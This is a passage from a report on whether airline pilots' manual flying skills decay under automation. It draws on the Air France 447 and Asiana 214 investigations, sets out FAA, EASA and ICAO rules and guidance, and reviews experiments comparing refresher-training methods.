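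The co-pilots' ability to recognise a stall is more likely to have decayed. Pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours of flying. After that, the co-pilots had practised it only in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the Airbus A320, in 2004 for the pilot flying and 1998 for his colleague. They flew those exercises at about 10,000 feet and knew the warning was coming. The BEA points out that the safety system relied on pilots retaining the ability to recognise an approaching stall and respond, despite having so little practice.

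Pilots can forget a lot in five or ten years. But the investigators had no measurement of how well either man could originally recognise an unexpected stall, and both may never have learned to do so from an exercise in which the trainee knows what is coming. The BEA didn't distinguish between losing the skill and never learning it. It wrote that current training limited pilots' abilities "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

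An internal Air France safety review is ambiguous in the same way. It found that long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch for the airline sometimes had poor flying abilities. Lack of recent practice is the obvious possible explanation for the long-haul pilots, but those trained from scratch may have had too little experience to begin with.

### Misleading cues and surprise

The Air France crew had several reasons to misread the situation. The flight director's command bars disappeared and came back more than once. When they reappeared just before the continuous stall warning, they were in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed them. He may also have mistaken the stalled aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed, since pilots learned in their theoretical training to associate shaking with both.

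The stall warning was misleading later in the fall. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the air whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up. The misleading warning can't explain how the stall began, but it would have made recovery harder even for a pilot in good practice.

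Surprise probably mattered from the start. The BEA concluded that the failure completely surprised the pilots and that their emotional reaction weakened their teamwork. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so the pilots may not have taken in the stall warning.

Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in the cruise provide a rough comparison. Many didn't apply the procedure and some distrusted the stall warning, but none of the known events involved a significant departure from the flight path. Air France 447 therefore differed in how the pilot moved the controls in the first minute. Hand control was central to the accident, but we can't tell from this whether the pilot had lost the skill, had never learned it at that altitude, or still had it and was too startled to use it.

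### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The official account is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The weather was clear, but the airport's electronic glide path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. They could use coloured lights beside the runway and a computed path on a cockpit display.

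The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, of which only 33.5 were on training flights in the 777. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours on the type but was teaching on a flight for the first time.

The recorded figures below come from the official report, which Albright reproduces at length in a case study. The heights above the path are calculated from the NTSB's figure of 1,650 feet for a correct three-degree path five nautical miles out.

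| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Height relative to a 3° path (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Descent rate (feet per minute) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14.1 | 4,800 | 250 above | 215 | 900 |
| 9.5 | 3,900 | 820 above | 185 | 1,000 |
| 6.3 | 2,600 | 540 above | 178 | 1,500 |
| 5.0 | 2,085 | 440 above | 174 | 1,000 |
| 3.5 | 1,500 | 330 above | 169 | 1,000 |
| 1.3 | 500 | 30 above | 137 | 1,200 |
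| 0.7 | 219 | 60 below | 122 | 900 |

The approach went wrong while the autopilot was still flying. A controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots, and the pilot set a lower speed in a mode that slows the aircraft by raising its nose. The descent rate fell to about 300 feet per minute, which left the aircraft too high. The usual rule of thumb is 300 feet of altitude for each mile to go, so with 9.5 miles left they should have been at about 2,850 feet. They were more than 1,000 feet above that. Working this out is a cognitive flying skill, separate from controlling the aircraft by hand.

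Being too high made the rest of the approach harder. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later flew it in a simulator from the five-mile point. When they started at the crew's height and speed, they could not get the aircraft stable by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. They managed it consistently from the correct height at the same speed.

To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. He had already set 3,000 feet as the target altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrust into "hold", a mode that leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control speed. A small display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

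The pilot now had to hold the path by hand and add thrust as the speed came down to its target. At 500 feet the aircraft was briefly on speed and almost on the path, but the engines were at idle and it was descending too fast. As the aircraft sank too low, he raised the nose, which slowed it further. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, the investigator Roger Cox counted 28 seconds between the speed dropping below its target and someone advancing the thrust levers. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

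### Did the Asiana pilot lose his skills?

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. All the pilot's earlier approaches on 777 training flights had used the instrument landing system. *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides from the investigation, describes him as experienced but says he "lacked critical flying skills". The NTSB concluded that if he had been given more chance to hand-fly the 777 in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. It also thought he would have made better use of trim, the adjustment that lets an aircraft hold its speed without steady pressure on the controls.

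That conclusion mostly concerns practice the pilot had never had on this aircraft. The probable cause doesn't mention loss of skill, and the contributing factors include inadequate training in visual approaches. But two of his weaknesses could be partly due to skill decay.

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes William Bramble, the NTSB's senior human performance investigator, as saying that the mental part of planning a descent "can atrophy from lack of practice" when pilots always have precise guidance. Bramble added that the pilot had not recently practised the mental work of a long, straight-in approach without such guidance. The pilot had been an airline captain since 2005, so he had probably planned many descents competently. Bramble's explanation fits the navigation errors in the 747 simulator study, but he was describing a general risk and had no earlier test of this pilot.

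The other is trimming. After disconnecting the autopilot, the pilot never trimmed the aircraft, so at approach speed he was pulling on the control column with 15 or 20 pounds of force. As the aircraft slowed further, the pull increased by only a few pounds, which was hard to feel. Bramble suggested that the habit came from the Airbus A320, which the pilot had flown without trimming by hand. But before moving to the A320 in 2007, the pilot had spent about a decade on Boeing 737s and 747s, which pilots do trim by hand. He may have lost the habit of trimming, or a newer habit may have displaced it.

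The evidence for confusion about the automation is much stronger than the evidence for decayed skill. The pilot told investigators that autothrust would always maintain the selected speed, and that it would resume control after he moved the levers by hand. Several Asiana instructors also misunderstood it. In a separate statement that Albright reproduces, the NTSB member Robert Sumwalt described how an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed in 2010 when the similar system on a 787 did not maintain speed in the same mode. If well-qualified pilots misunderstood the system, a shortage of hand flying is unlikely to be the main reason this pilot did.

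But a pilot can notice that the aircraft is slowing down without understanding the mode. Cox argues that the crew should have corrected the speed and path first, whatever the autothrust was doing. Their failure involved attention as well as skill. According to Rosenkrans, the instructor, a former air force pilot, didn't detect the low speed for about 17 seconds. The crew were busy and believed that autothrust was controlling the speed. They were also flying at an hour when they would normally have been asleep. The NTSB attributed the late decision to abandon the landing partly to surprise and partly to confusion over which pilot should make that decision.

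Fear of hand flying may have played a part too. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* reports that one simulator instructor told the NTSB manual flying was a "big scare for everybody" at Asiana, because pilots expected criticism for any recorded mistake. The pilot of flight 214 said he felt stressed about the visual approach. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the airline for more manual flight in training and line operations.

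### Counting errors across many accidents

Two accidents can't show how often poor manual flying contributes to crashes. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group carried out the broadest US review of the subject, and the FAA published its final report in 2013. SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive review since 1996, with 28 findings and 18 recommendations. The first recommendation was about maintaining manual flying skills. The review's main themes included concern about the degradation of pilots' knowledge and skills, complexity, and the growing dependence of aviation systems on one another. Cox notes that the group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and might be reluctant to intervene.

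Studies like this have to classify what went wrong, and a category such as "manual handling error" covers very different things. An analyst could reasonably use it for both Air France 447, which involved large, unnecessary movements of the controls, and Asiana 214, which involved a failure to add thrust. The label would be the same whether the pilot had lost a skill, never learned it, misunderstood a mode or frozen in surprise. In its last recommendation, the working group addressed this wider problem by calling for analysts with the right expertise, explicit attention to underlying factors, and guidance on the limits of different data sources and classification systems.

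Incident reports are more numerous than accidents but are limited as evidence of lost skill. Puentes (2011), in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, examined voluntary reports to NASA about unstable approaches that pilots had flown by hand. Puentes found no significant difference between aircraft with traditional and advanced cockpits, between regional and major airlines, or between international and domestic flights. If rare practice makes approaches worse, international crews should have more trouble. But Puentes concluded that voluntary reports cannot reveal differences in manual skill.

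### Why a share of accidents can't show a trend

Suppose airlines have 20 accidents a year, and pilots mishandle the controls in five of them, or 25%. New warning systems then prevent 12 of the other 15. Mishandling now occurs in five of the remaining eight, or 63%, even though pilots fly as well as before. The share rises because automation has prevented other accidents.

Counting the accidents instead of taking a share solves only part of the problem. The expected number of accidents from mishandled takeovers is:

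A = F × t × m × c

The number of accidents is the product of four quantities: the number of flights, the average number of unplanned takeovers per flight, the share of takeovers that pilots mishandle, and the share of mishandled takeovers that end in an accident. Skill decay should raise the share that pilots mishandle. But if decay doubles that share while better equipment halves the number of takeovers per flight, and nothing else changes, the number of accidents stays the same and the decay does not show in the accident record.

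To estimate m, analysts would have to count the takeovers that went well, which rarely lead to an investigation. Without those cases for comparison, it is also hard to interpret the decisions of a crew that crashed. The Asiana pilots should have abandoned their approach at 500 feet, but the NTSB cites industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Because the mistake is so common, it is weak evidence that these pilots were less skilled than others.

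The timing of hand flying also distorts the figures. Puentes cites Boeing data in which 53% of fatal airline accidents since 1959 happened during take-off and landing, which pilots fly mostly by hand. The aircraft is then close to the ground, with little time or height to correct a mistake, so accidents would cluster there even if pilots had lost no skill. The high share of accidents in the few minutes of each flight that pilots fly by hand therefore doesn't by itself show that hand flying is far more dangerous than automated flight.

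### How much should we blame decay?

The best argument that decay contributes to accidents combines evidence from the crashes and the experiments. Airline pilots who make few landings fly less precisely, and experienced pilots make serious errors in navigation tasks they no longer practise. Both accident crews failed at tasks they had practised little, or not at all, in recent times. Decay could also do harm indirectly. The BEA judged that handling the aircraft probably took the Air France pilot's full attention, and that losing control of the flight path made it impossible for the crew to understand what had failed. A pilot who could hold the aircraft steady with little effort would have had more attention left for the airspeed problem.

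Supporters of this view can also point out that accident investigators have difficulty detecting skill decay, since airlines seldom have an earlier test of how a pilot handled an unexpected stall at 38,000 feet. If an official list of causes omits "skill decay", that is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

Sceptics can reply that the same difficulty makes it too easy to blame decay for almost any mistake. In both accidents, the better-documented problems were missing training and misleading or poorly understood equipment. Crews also made similar errors long before computers managed the whole flight. Puentes recalls Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 after its crew, preoccupied with a burned-out light bulb, failed to notice that the autopilot wasn't holding their altitude. More hand flying might not have prevented that accident. Accident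 rates have also fallen as aircraft have become more automated, so any harm from decay must have been smaller than the combined benefit of automation and other safety improvements.

That last point concerns automation's overall effect and doesn't show that skill decay is harmless. An industry can become much safer and still have some accidents that better-practised pilots would have avoided. Air France 447 and Asiana 214 may be two such accidents. Lack of relevant practice probably contributed to each, but the evidence that the pilots never received that practice is stronger than the evidence that they once had the skills and lost them.

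## What do aviation regulators require and recommend?

US airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days and practise a short list of hand-flown manoeuvres in a simulator every two or three years. Beyond such rules, most of what regulators have published on manual flying is advice that airlines are free to ignore, including nearly everything about practice during line operations.

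### Three take-offs and landings in 90 days

The US recency rule, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Those made in an approved full flight simulator count too.

A pilot who misses the deadline must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, in the aircraft or a simulator. One take-off must include a simulated engine failure. One landing must follow an instrument landing system approach to the lowest limit the airline may use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. According to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, this has always been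 routine for relief pilots, the extra crew members on long international flights. During the pandemic, many domestic pilots had to do it too.

The minimum of three landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul pilots in the Munich experiments averaged more than twice as many, yet they flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots.

The rule also leaves most manual skills untested. It doesn't mention the autopilot, flight director or autothrust, so a pilot who takes over at 500 feet gets the same credit as one who flies the whole approach on raw data. By contrast, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers captains at smaller commercial operators, counts only take-offs and landings made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither recency rule requires pilots to hand-fly in the cruise, navigate without the flight management computer or diagnose a faulty instrument.

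Pilots now lift airliners off the runway by hand, so the three take-offs in the recency rule guarantee at least a little manual flying. Automated take-off may weaken that guarantee. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Embraer's system is billed as the first of its kind for commercial passenger jets. If crews start using automatic take-offs, the FAA will have to decide whether they count, because the rule's wording doesn't settle this.

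### Compulsory practice in the simulator

A second US rule deals directly with manual handling. The FAA published it in November 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* calls the subject "extended envelope training", meaning training near or beyond the edges of normal flight. Pilots must complete these exercises satisfactorily in an advanced simulator:

| Exercise | Repeat at least every |
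|---|---:|
| Slow flight by hand | 24 months |
| Loss of reliable airspeed, flown by hand | 24 months |
| Instrument departure and arrival by hand | 24 months |
| Recovery from an upset, such as an extreme bank or pitch | 24 months |
| Recovery from a full stall, guided by an instructor | 24 months |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months |

On aircraft with a stick pusher, a device that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall, pilots must also practise recovering after it activates. An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask the FAA to approve another method for up to 12 months, and can apply for an extension.

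Several of these exercises correspond to gaps in the Air France crew's training. For example, US airline pilots must now practise stall recovery every two years. But the regulation doesn't specify an altitude, and trainees whose instructor guides the recovery know the stall is coming, as the Air France co-pilots did in their training.

The rule also sets no minimum time for any exercise. A pilot could follow the flight director along a route stored in the computer and still count the arrival as "manually controlled", since the regulation doesn't require either to be off. Loss of airspeed indication is the only instrument failure on the list, and the list omits navigating by radio beacon, which gave the 747 pilots so much trouble.

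Pierobon's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40* describes an EU regulation that also made upset training compulsory. Since December 2019, it has been required in every course for a commercial or airline pilot's licence, with further training when pilots qualify on a particular type. Sunjoo Advani, whose survey of training managers was described earlier, told Halldale that upset training is only a partial solution, since pilots need it partly because their ordinary hand flying is weak.

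Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, took a more direct approach. It told Pierobon that it had recently introduced a policy requiring pilots to demonstrate competency in hand flying during their annual proficiency checks. An examiner judges the quality of their flying, which a recency requirement doesn't assess because it only sets how often they must fly by hand. The choice of exercise matters, because a few minutes spent following the flight director would test much less than a raw-data approach in a crosswind.

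### From safety alerts to a circular

The FAA first advised airlines on manual flying in a January 2013 safety alert. It encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on regular flights. Airlines don't have to follow the recommendations in such alerts. The FAA issued a second alert in 2017. According to Pierobon, the two alerts together also suggested extra hand-flown manoeuvres that airlines could add to their training.

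The Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported in September 2013. The FAA set up a committee on airline training in January 2014, and the committee began issuing recommendations in 2015. The agency turned these into detailed guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123, in November 2022 and still lists the circular as active.

The FAA describes the circular, which has no legal force, as one acceptable way to meet existing training rules. The agency is relying on those rules when it writes that pilots "must" be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight.

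The FAA bases its guidance on airline policy on the principle that every pilot should be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand. It says airlines should identify suitable opportunities for practice and avoid requiring automation so often that skills suffer. Airlines should also treat proficiency as a responsibility they share with their pilots, and plan how pilots will regain their skills after short and long absences.

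The FAA says airlines should encourage pilots in line operations to hand-fly the entire departure and arrival at least periodically, "and potentially the entire flight". Pilots hand-flying a whole flight would normally have to stay below 29,000 feet, because airlines must use the autopilot in the airspace above that. The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different systems switched off, such as the autopilot alone or the autopilot, autothrust and flight director together. Pilots can also practise controlling the thrust themselves while the autopilot stays on.

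The captain should decide each time whether conditions are suitable for manual flying, considering factors such as weather, terrain, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience and condition. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daytime weather. Relief pilots may spend a long flight in the cockpit without making the take-off or landing, so airlines should have specific policies to give them regular time at the controls.

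The FAA also discourages quotas unless "validated scientific evidence" supports them. Its example of a quota to avoid is ten hours of hand flying a month, roughly nine times what the short-haul pilots in Munich probably got. No study has established how many hours are enough, so this advice effectively rules out quotas for now. A quota could also lead a tired crew short of its monthly total to hand-fly an approach it should have left to the autopilot. However, the FAA does enforce the recency requirement, which is itself a quota.

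### What the circular recommends for training

Every training programme should teach and assess manual flying. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the compulsory hand-flown exercises in advance, so a good result may not reflect their underlying skill. It therefore recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. The crew of Asiana 214 mishandled a similar task.

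Where an exercise begins affects which skills it tests. If it starts on final approach with the flaps and landing gear already down, the pilot mostly demonstrates manual control. If it starts during the descent, the pilot also has to plan the approach, manage speed and height, talk to controllers and deal with changes. The FAA writes that only the longer version can show whether a pilot is proficient at visual approaches.

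The FAA also wants training scenarios to continue past the pilots' first response. In a runaway trim failure, where the trim moves when it shouldn't, it would have pilots diagnose the problem, run the checklists and land the damaged aircraft by hand, rather than stop after the first memorised actions.

Other suggested exercises include a raw-data approach on one engine, flight with a hydraulic failure, and the loss of all engines. These may be hard to fit in, because compulsory exercises already take up much of each session and longer scenarios would take up more.

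The circular contains little evidence that skills have decayed. The FAA writes that analyses of accidents, incidents and routine operations have identified degraded manual skills as "a potential vulnerability", but the only document it cites there is its own 2017 alert. The FAA also says that limited practice "may contribute" to a gap between pilots' proficiency and what they need when they suddenly have to take over. That is a fair reading of the experiments, though weaker than some headlines on the subject.

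### The Inspector General's audit

Auditors looked into the effect of the first alert soon after the FAA issued it. Two senior members of Congress had asked the US Department of Transportation (DOT) to examine how the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation and manual flying. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016). The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and the FAA offices that supervised them.

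The FAA knew very little about how much pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis had validated the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

Barry's later data suggest that the estimate was roughly right for short flights. Four minutes of hand flying in a 72-minute flight means the autopilot was on about 94% of the time. On a ten-hour flight, the same four minutes would put the figure above 99%. A single industry-wide percentage therefore doesn't show how widely practice varies among pilots.

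The FAA hadn't checked whether the 2013 alert had increased hand flying. One airline's policy shows how easily the advice could fail. It told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand fly only in "low-threat" environments. The policy appeared to the DOT Office of Inspector General to reflect the FAA's recommendation, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

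None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying in initial simulator training, and neither the airlines nor the FAA tracked which exercises pilots flew by hand. One airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. FAA tests of take-offs, landings and abnormal events also allowed varying amounts of automation, so passing them was little evidence of how well a pilot could fly manually. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the agency said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of a mistake.

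The FAA was asking airlines for more hand flying, but its own plans for the airspace were also reducing opportunities to practice it. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that depend on advanced automation. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of arrival routes of this kind, which save fuel and let more aircraft use the same airspace.

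### Did the FAA act on the audit?

The first of the auditors' two recommendations was to develop measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots in monitoring, which means checking the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The FAA agreed to write guidance on monitoring duties by January 2017 but rejected basing training on such measures.

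Second, the auditors recommended that the FAA create standards for deciding whether pilots get enough training to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual flying skills. The FAA agreed and said that its 2013 training rule already addressed this. The auditors replied that the agency hadn't explained how it knew the rule's extra exercises would be enough.

Both recommendations were still "open and unresolved" when the audit came out in January 2016, and it is unclear whether the Inspector General later closed them. The 2022 circular partly overlaps with them. It has a chapter on monitoring and tells airlines to evaluate manual flying regularly. But it sets no standard for how much practice is enough, which was the main point of the second recommendation.

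### Europe's more cautious advice

EASA issued a bulletin on manual flying in April 2013, three months after the first US alert, and revised it on 23 June 2025. Like the US circular, it is not mandatory. It encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on regular flights. It also recommends that each airline identify suitable opportunities for manual flying and describe the conditions and procedures for it in its operations manual.

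EASA lists eight factors for choosing those opportunities: phase of flight, workload, altitude, weather, traffic density, air traffic control procedures, pilot and crew experience, and the airline's operational experience. For altitude, it specifies airspace without reduced vertical separation, which excludes the normal cruising levels of most jets. It adds that the list is incomplete and that pilots must understand when they have to use automation.

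Airlines should then use flight data monitoring to see whether hand flying changes the "number, magnitude and pattern" of deviations from their usual precision, and adjust their policies if it does. The 2013 version recommended basing training on such data only for airlines with a particular kind of alternative training programme, but the revised version recommends it for all airlines.

EASA explicitly distances itself from the FAA on one point. It recommends the US circular as a source of detailed guidance, but observes that the circular "suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight during normal operations". EASA thinks airlines should carefully assess the conditions before letting pilots practise on commercial flights. The two documents compare as follows:

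| | FAA circular (2022) | EASA bulletin (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None |
| How much hand flying on the line | Whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, potentially whole flights | When feasible, after careful assessment |
| Who chooses the occasion | The captain, case by case | The airline identifies opportunities and sets conditions |
| Which systems to switch off | Gives five combinations of settings | Gives no combinations |
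| Use of recorded flight data | One of several sources for checking policies | Main way of weighing benefits against drawbacks |

The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, since the FAA also tells captains to consider weather, traffic and workload. But the European document gives more support to an airline that wants to restrict hand flying to quiet, clear days below 10,000 feet.

EASA also judged that the problem currently "does not warrant" a safety directive, which would have obliged airlines to act under EU rules. This is consistent with the bulletin's statement that continuous use of automation "could lead to potential degradation" of manual handling. EASA used the same words in 2013, so 12 years of further research evidently didn't persuade it to strengthen the claim.

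The 2013 version based that claim partly on an EASA survey about cockpit automation. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 80% of the 151 respondents thought basic manual and cognitive flying skills decline through lack of practice. The survey was small, asked only for opinions and did not test anyone's flying. EASA does not cite it in the revised bulletin.

### From the 2019 Assembly to Circular 361

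In 2019, the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago presented *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* to the ICAO Assembly, a meeting of the organization's member countries. They argued that greater automation had improved safety but was probably depriving pilots of practice. They also pointed out that ICAO's standards on upset training had left out many of the simulator exercises the FAA requires.

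The four countries asked ICAO to find out how widespread automation dependence was by examining training and airline policies in a representative sample of countries. They also wanted it to define the competencies that manual flying requires, recommend ways to maintain them, and check whether a licence adequately prepares a new co-pilot for airline work. A new expert panel would do this work.

An update of the US working group's review found that a manual flying error caused or contributed to 92% of the accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016 that involved flight path management. A high percentage is unsurprising because the group had selected accidents in which something went wrong with the flight path, and the figure doesn't show how many of the pilots had lost a skill.

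The FAA told Pierobon that the proposal for a panel received "overwhelming support" in the Assembly's technical commission. ICAO created one, and ICAO's *Personnel training and licensing* lists increasing automation among its main topics.

The panel produced a study of automation, which ICAO published as Circular 361. Massy-Beresford and Broderick, in *ICAO Study*, describe what appears to be the same work, which found that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand flying. Massy-Beresford, in *Automation Dependence Evident Globally, ICAO Study Suggests*, adds that the problem is global. The deficiency does not necessarily mean that pilots' skills had decayed.

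### The dispute over competency-based training

The United States and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations cited Circular 361 in a paper they submitted to the ICAO Assembly in July 2025. The paper was mainly about competency-based training, in which instructors grade pilots against a set of defined abilities. The two sponsors argued that ICAO should reconsider some of its definitions of what a competent pilot can do, because the study had raised concerns about how training and airline operations treat manual and automated flight.

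The sponsors also had a more basic objection, which was that no trial had compared ICAO's version of competency-based training with conventional training, and no data showed that it was as good or better. Instructors also graded inconsistently, within and between airlines. When instructors grade the same approach differently, an airline can't tell whether a pilot's grade fell because the pilot flew worse or because the instructor was stricter. The sponsors wanted ICAO to fix these problems before changing its licensing standards, and to keep the current minimum training hours until then.

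Some industry organisations maintain that the method works and could reduce training hours. The paper's sponsors suspect these organisations of conflicts of interest, although a federation of pilots' unions also has interests. Few countries have tried the method on a large scale. In a 2023 ICAO survey, 52% of the 67 countries that replied had not implemented it, and only 10% had implemented more than half of it.

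ICAO's Personnel Training and Licensing Panel has made slow progress on automation. *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* (Straume, 2026), a report to an air traffic controllers' conference in April 2026, still lists "Automation Dependency" among the panel's 13 active tasks. Straume describes developments on several of the others, such as electronic licences and English tests, but reports none on this one. The panel is moving faster on competency-based training. It is drafting amendments to the licensing standards, according to the controllers' federation (IFATCA, 2026), which is the step that the United States and the pilots' federation wanted to delay.

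### Has any of this changed pilots' skill?

No regulator appears to have shown that any of these measures improved pilots' manual flying or slowed its decay. Even the FAA's planned survey on its 2017 alert would have covered only what airlines had done in response, not whether their pilots flew any better.

Measures that have never been properly evaluated may still work. The link found in Munich between recent landings and precision is a good reason to expect that more practice would help. But regulators don't know how much practice their advice has produced or how much it has improved pilots' skills.

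Accidents are too rare to show whether a policy of more manual flying works, and routine flight data could mislead. If pilots fly more approaches by hand under a new policy, the airline may record more deviations at first even if every pilot is improving, because the autopilot flies more precisely. An airline that followed EASA's advice on flight data too literally might then abandon a policy that was working. It should compare hand-flown approaches with earlier hand-flown ones, preferably by the same pilots.

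A simple before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable. US airlines had to comply with the simulator rule by 2019, and a year later the pandemic grounded many of their pilots. Any change in skill between 2018 and 2021 would reflect both events. One solution is to compare an airline that adopts a measure with a similar one that doesn't:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the average scores at the first airline before and after a new policy, and B₁ and B₂ are the average scores at the second airline on the same dates. Suppose pilots at the first airline stray an average of 0.80 dots from the glide path before the policy and 0.60 dots a year later, while those at the second go from 0.75 to 0.70. The estimated effect is −0.20 − (−0.05), or −0.15 dots. This assumes that scores at the two airlines would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is more plausible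 if a regulator randomly chooses which airline adopts it first.

Airlines already check their pilots regularly in simulators. If they added one standard raw-data approach to these checks and kept the recordings, they could score pilots from the recordings instead of relying on instructors' grades.

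## What can refresher training restore, and where does it fall short?

A short refresher can restore part of a fading skill, especially if people perform the task instead of only thinking about it. It prepares them less reliably for a failure that comes without warning. In one experiment, airline pilots who had just practised recovering from stalls followed the procedure much less closely when a stall surprised them.

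### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

The most detailed comparison of refreshers comes from a simulated waste-water plant. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments, each of which taught 80 engineering students to start the plant. The students had to set valves and heaters in the right order and at the right moment. For example, one tank had to hold more than 200 litres before they opened the next valve. They had three or four minutes for the whole start-up and also had to check the level in another tank every 50 seconds.

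The two-hour course included four start-ups with a manual and four without. In the first experiment, the procedure was a fixed list of 13 steps. The second experiment added steps that depended on a temperature, and the third added a short second procedure to carry out at the same time.

A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher lasting about half an hour. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt and was told that a town's water supply depended on it. The symbolic-rehearsal group put the steps in order, looked for mistakes in a written sequence and labelled valves on a picture of the screen, but didn't operate the plant. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows how many mistakes each group made on the first attempt, as a share of all possible mistakes.

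| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps that depend on temperature | Two procedures at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

In the three experiments combined, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none. Practice worked better than the skill test, which did about as well as symbolic rehearsal. In the second experiment alone, the three refreshers taken together had no significant advantage over no refresher in mistakes or output.

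Even practice didn't fully restore the skill. In the third week, the practice groups produced 28% to 68% as much purified gas as they had at the end of the course, while the groups with no refresher produced 5% to 25%. These figures exaggerate the loss because they compare each student's best of four attempts with a single first attempt.

The design also favoured practice, since the practice group started the plant four times and the skill-test group only once. The refresher groups had a further advantage over the group without one, because they had last worked on the task one week before the final test instead of two. Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they describe all three refreshers as taking about 30 minutes.

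The same two researchers had compared four refreshers in two earlier experiments on this plant, each with 68 people. In one, practice and a demonstration of the skill both helped people keep their ability to start the plant, though the demonstration took more mental effort. In the other, symbolic rehearsal and a written-style test of the procedure preserved people's knowledge, but their skill still declined moderately. Airline pilots who refresh a procedure with an online quiz may therefore be able to recite it but not carry it out smoothly. Similarly, the written scores of the private pilots tested in the 1980s didn't predict their errors in the air.

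### Why doing the task helps more

According to one theory, unused knowledge stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve. Rereading a manual gives people little practice at retrieving it, because the answer is on the page. In a test they have to recall the answer themselves, and psychologists have often found that tests help people remember verbal material better than further study does. Mental rehearsal can also require retrieval, but it leaves out handling the controls and timing the actions. Practising the real task includes both, and repetition makes the steps more automatic.

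Frank and Kluge did not find the usual advantage of tests over further practice. Colleagues suggested to them that this advantage is more likely with static material than with a plant that keeps changing while the operator works. They also think that practice matters most when people have to divide their attention, and that tests help more when there are many steps to remember. The evidence that tests help more with many steps is weak. In the experiment with the most steps, the skill-test group did not produce significantly more gas than the practice group, though its output was higher, and it made significantly more mistakes.

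The right refresher may also depend on who takes it. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) summarises a review of high-risk industries by Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, some of them its own researchers. It reports that even watching a video can help people recall a skill, but that less experienced staff benefit more from practical exercises than from mental repetition. A new first officer may therefore need more simulator time than a captain who once flew by hand every day. The reviewers caution that not much is known about refreshers in highly automated work.

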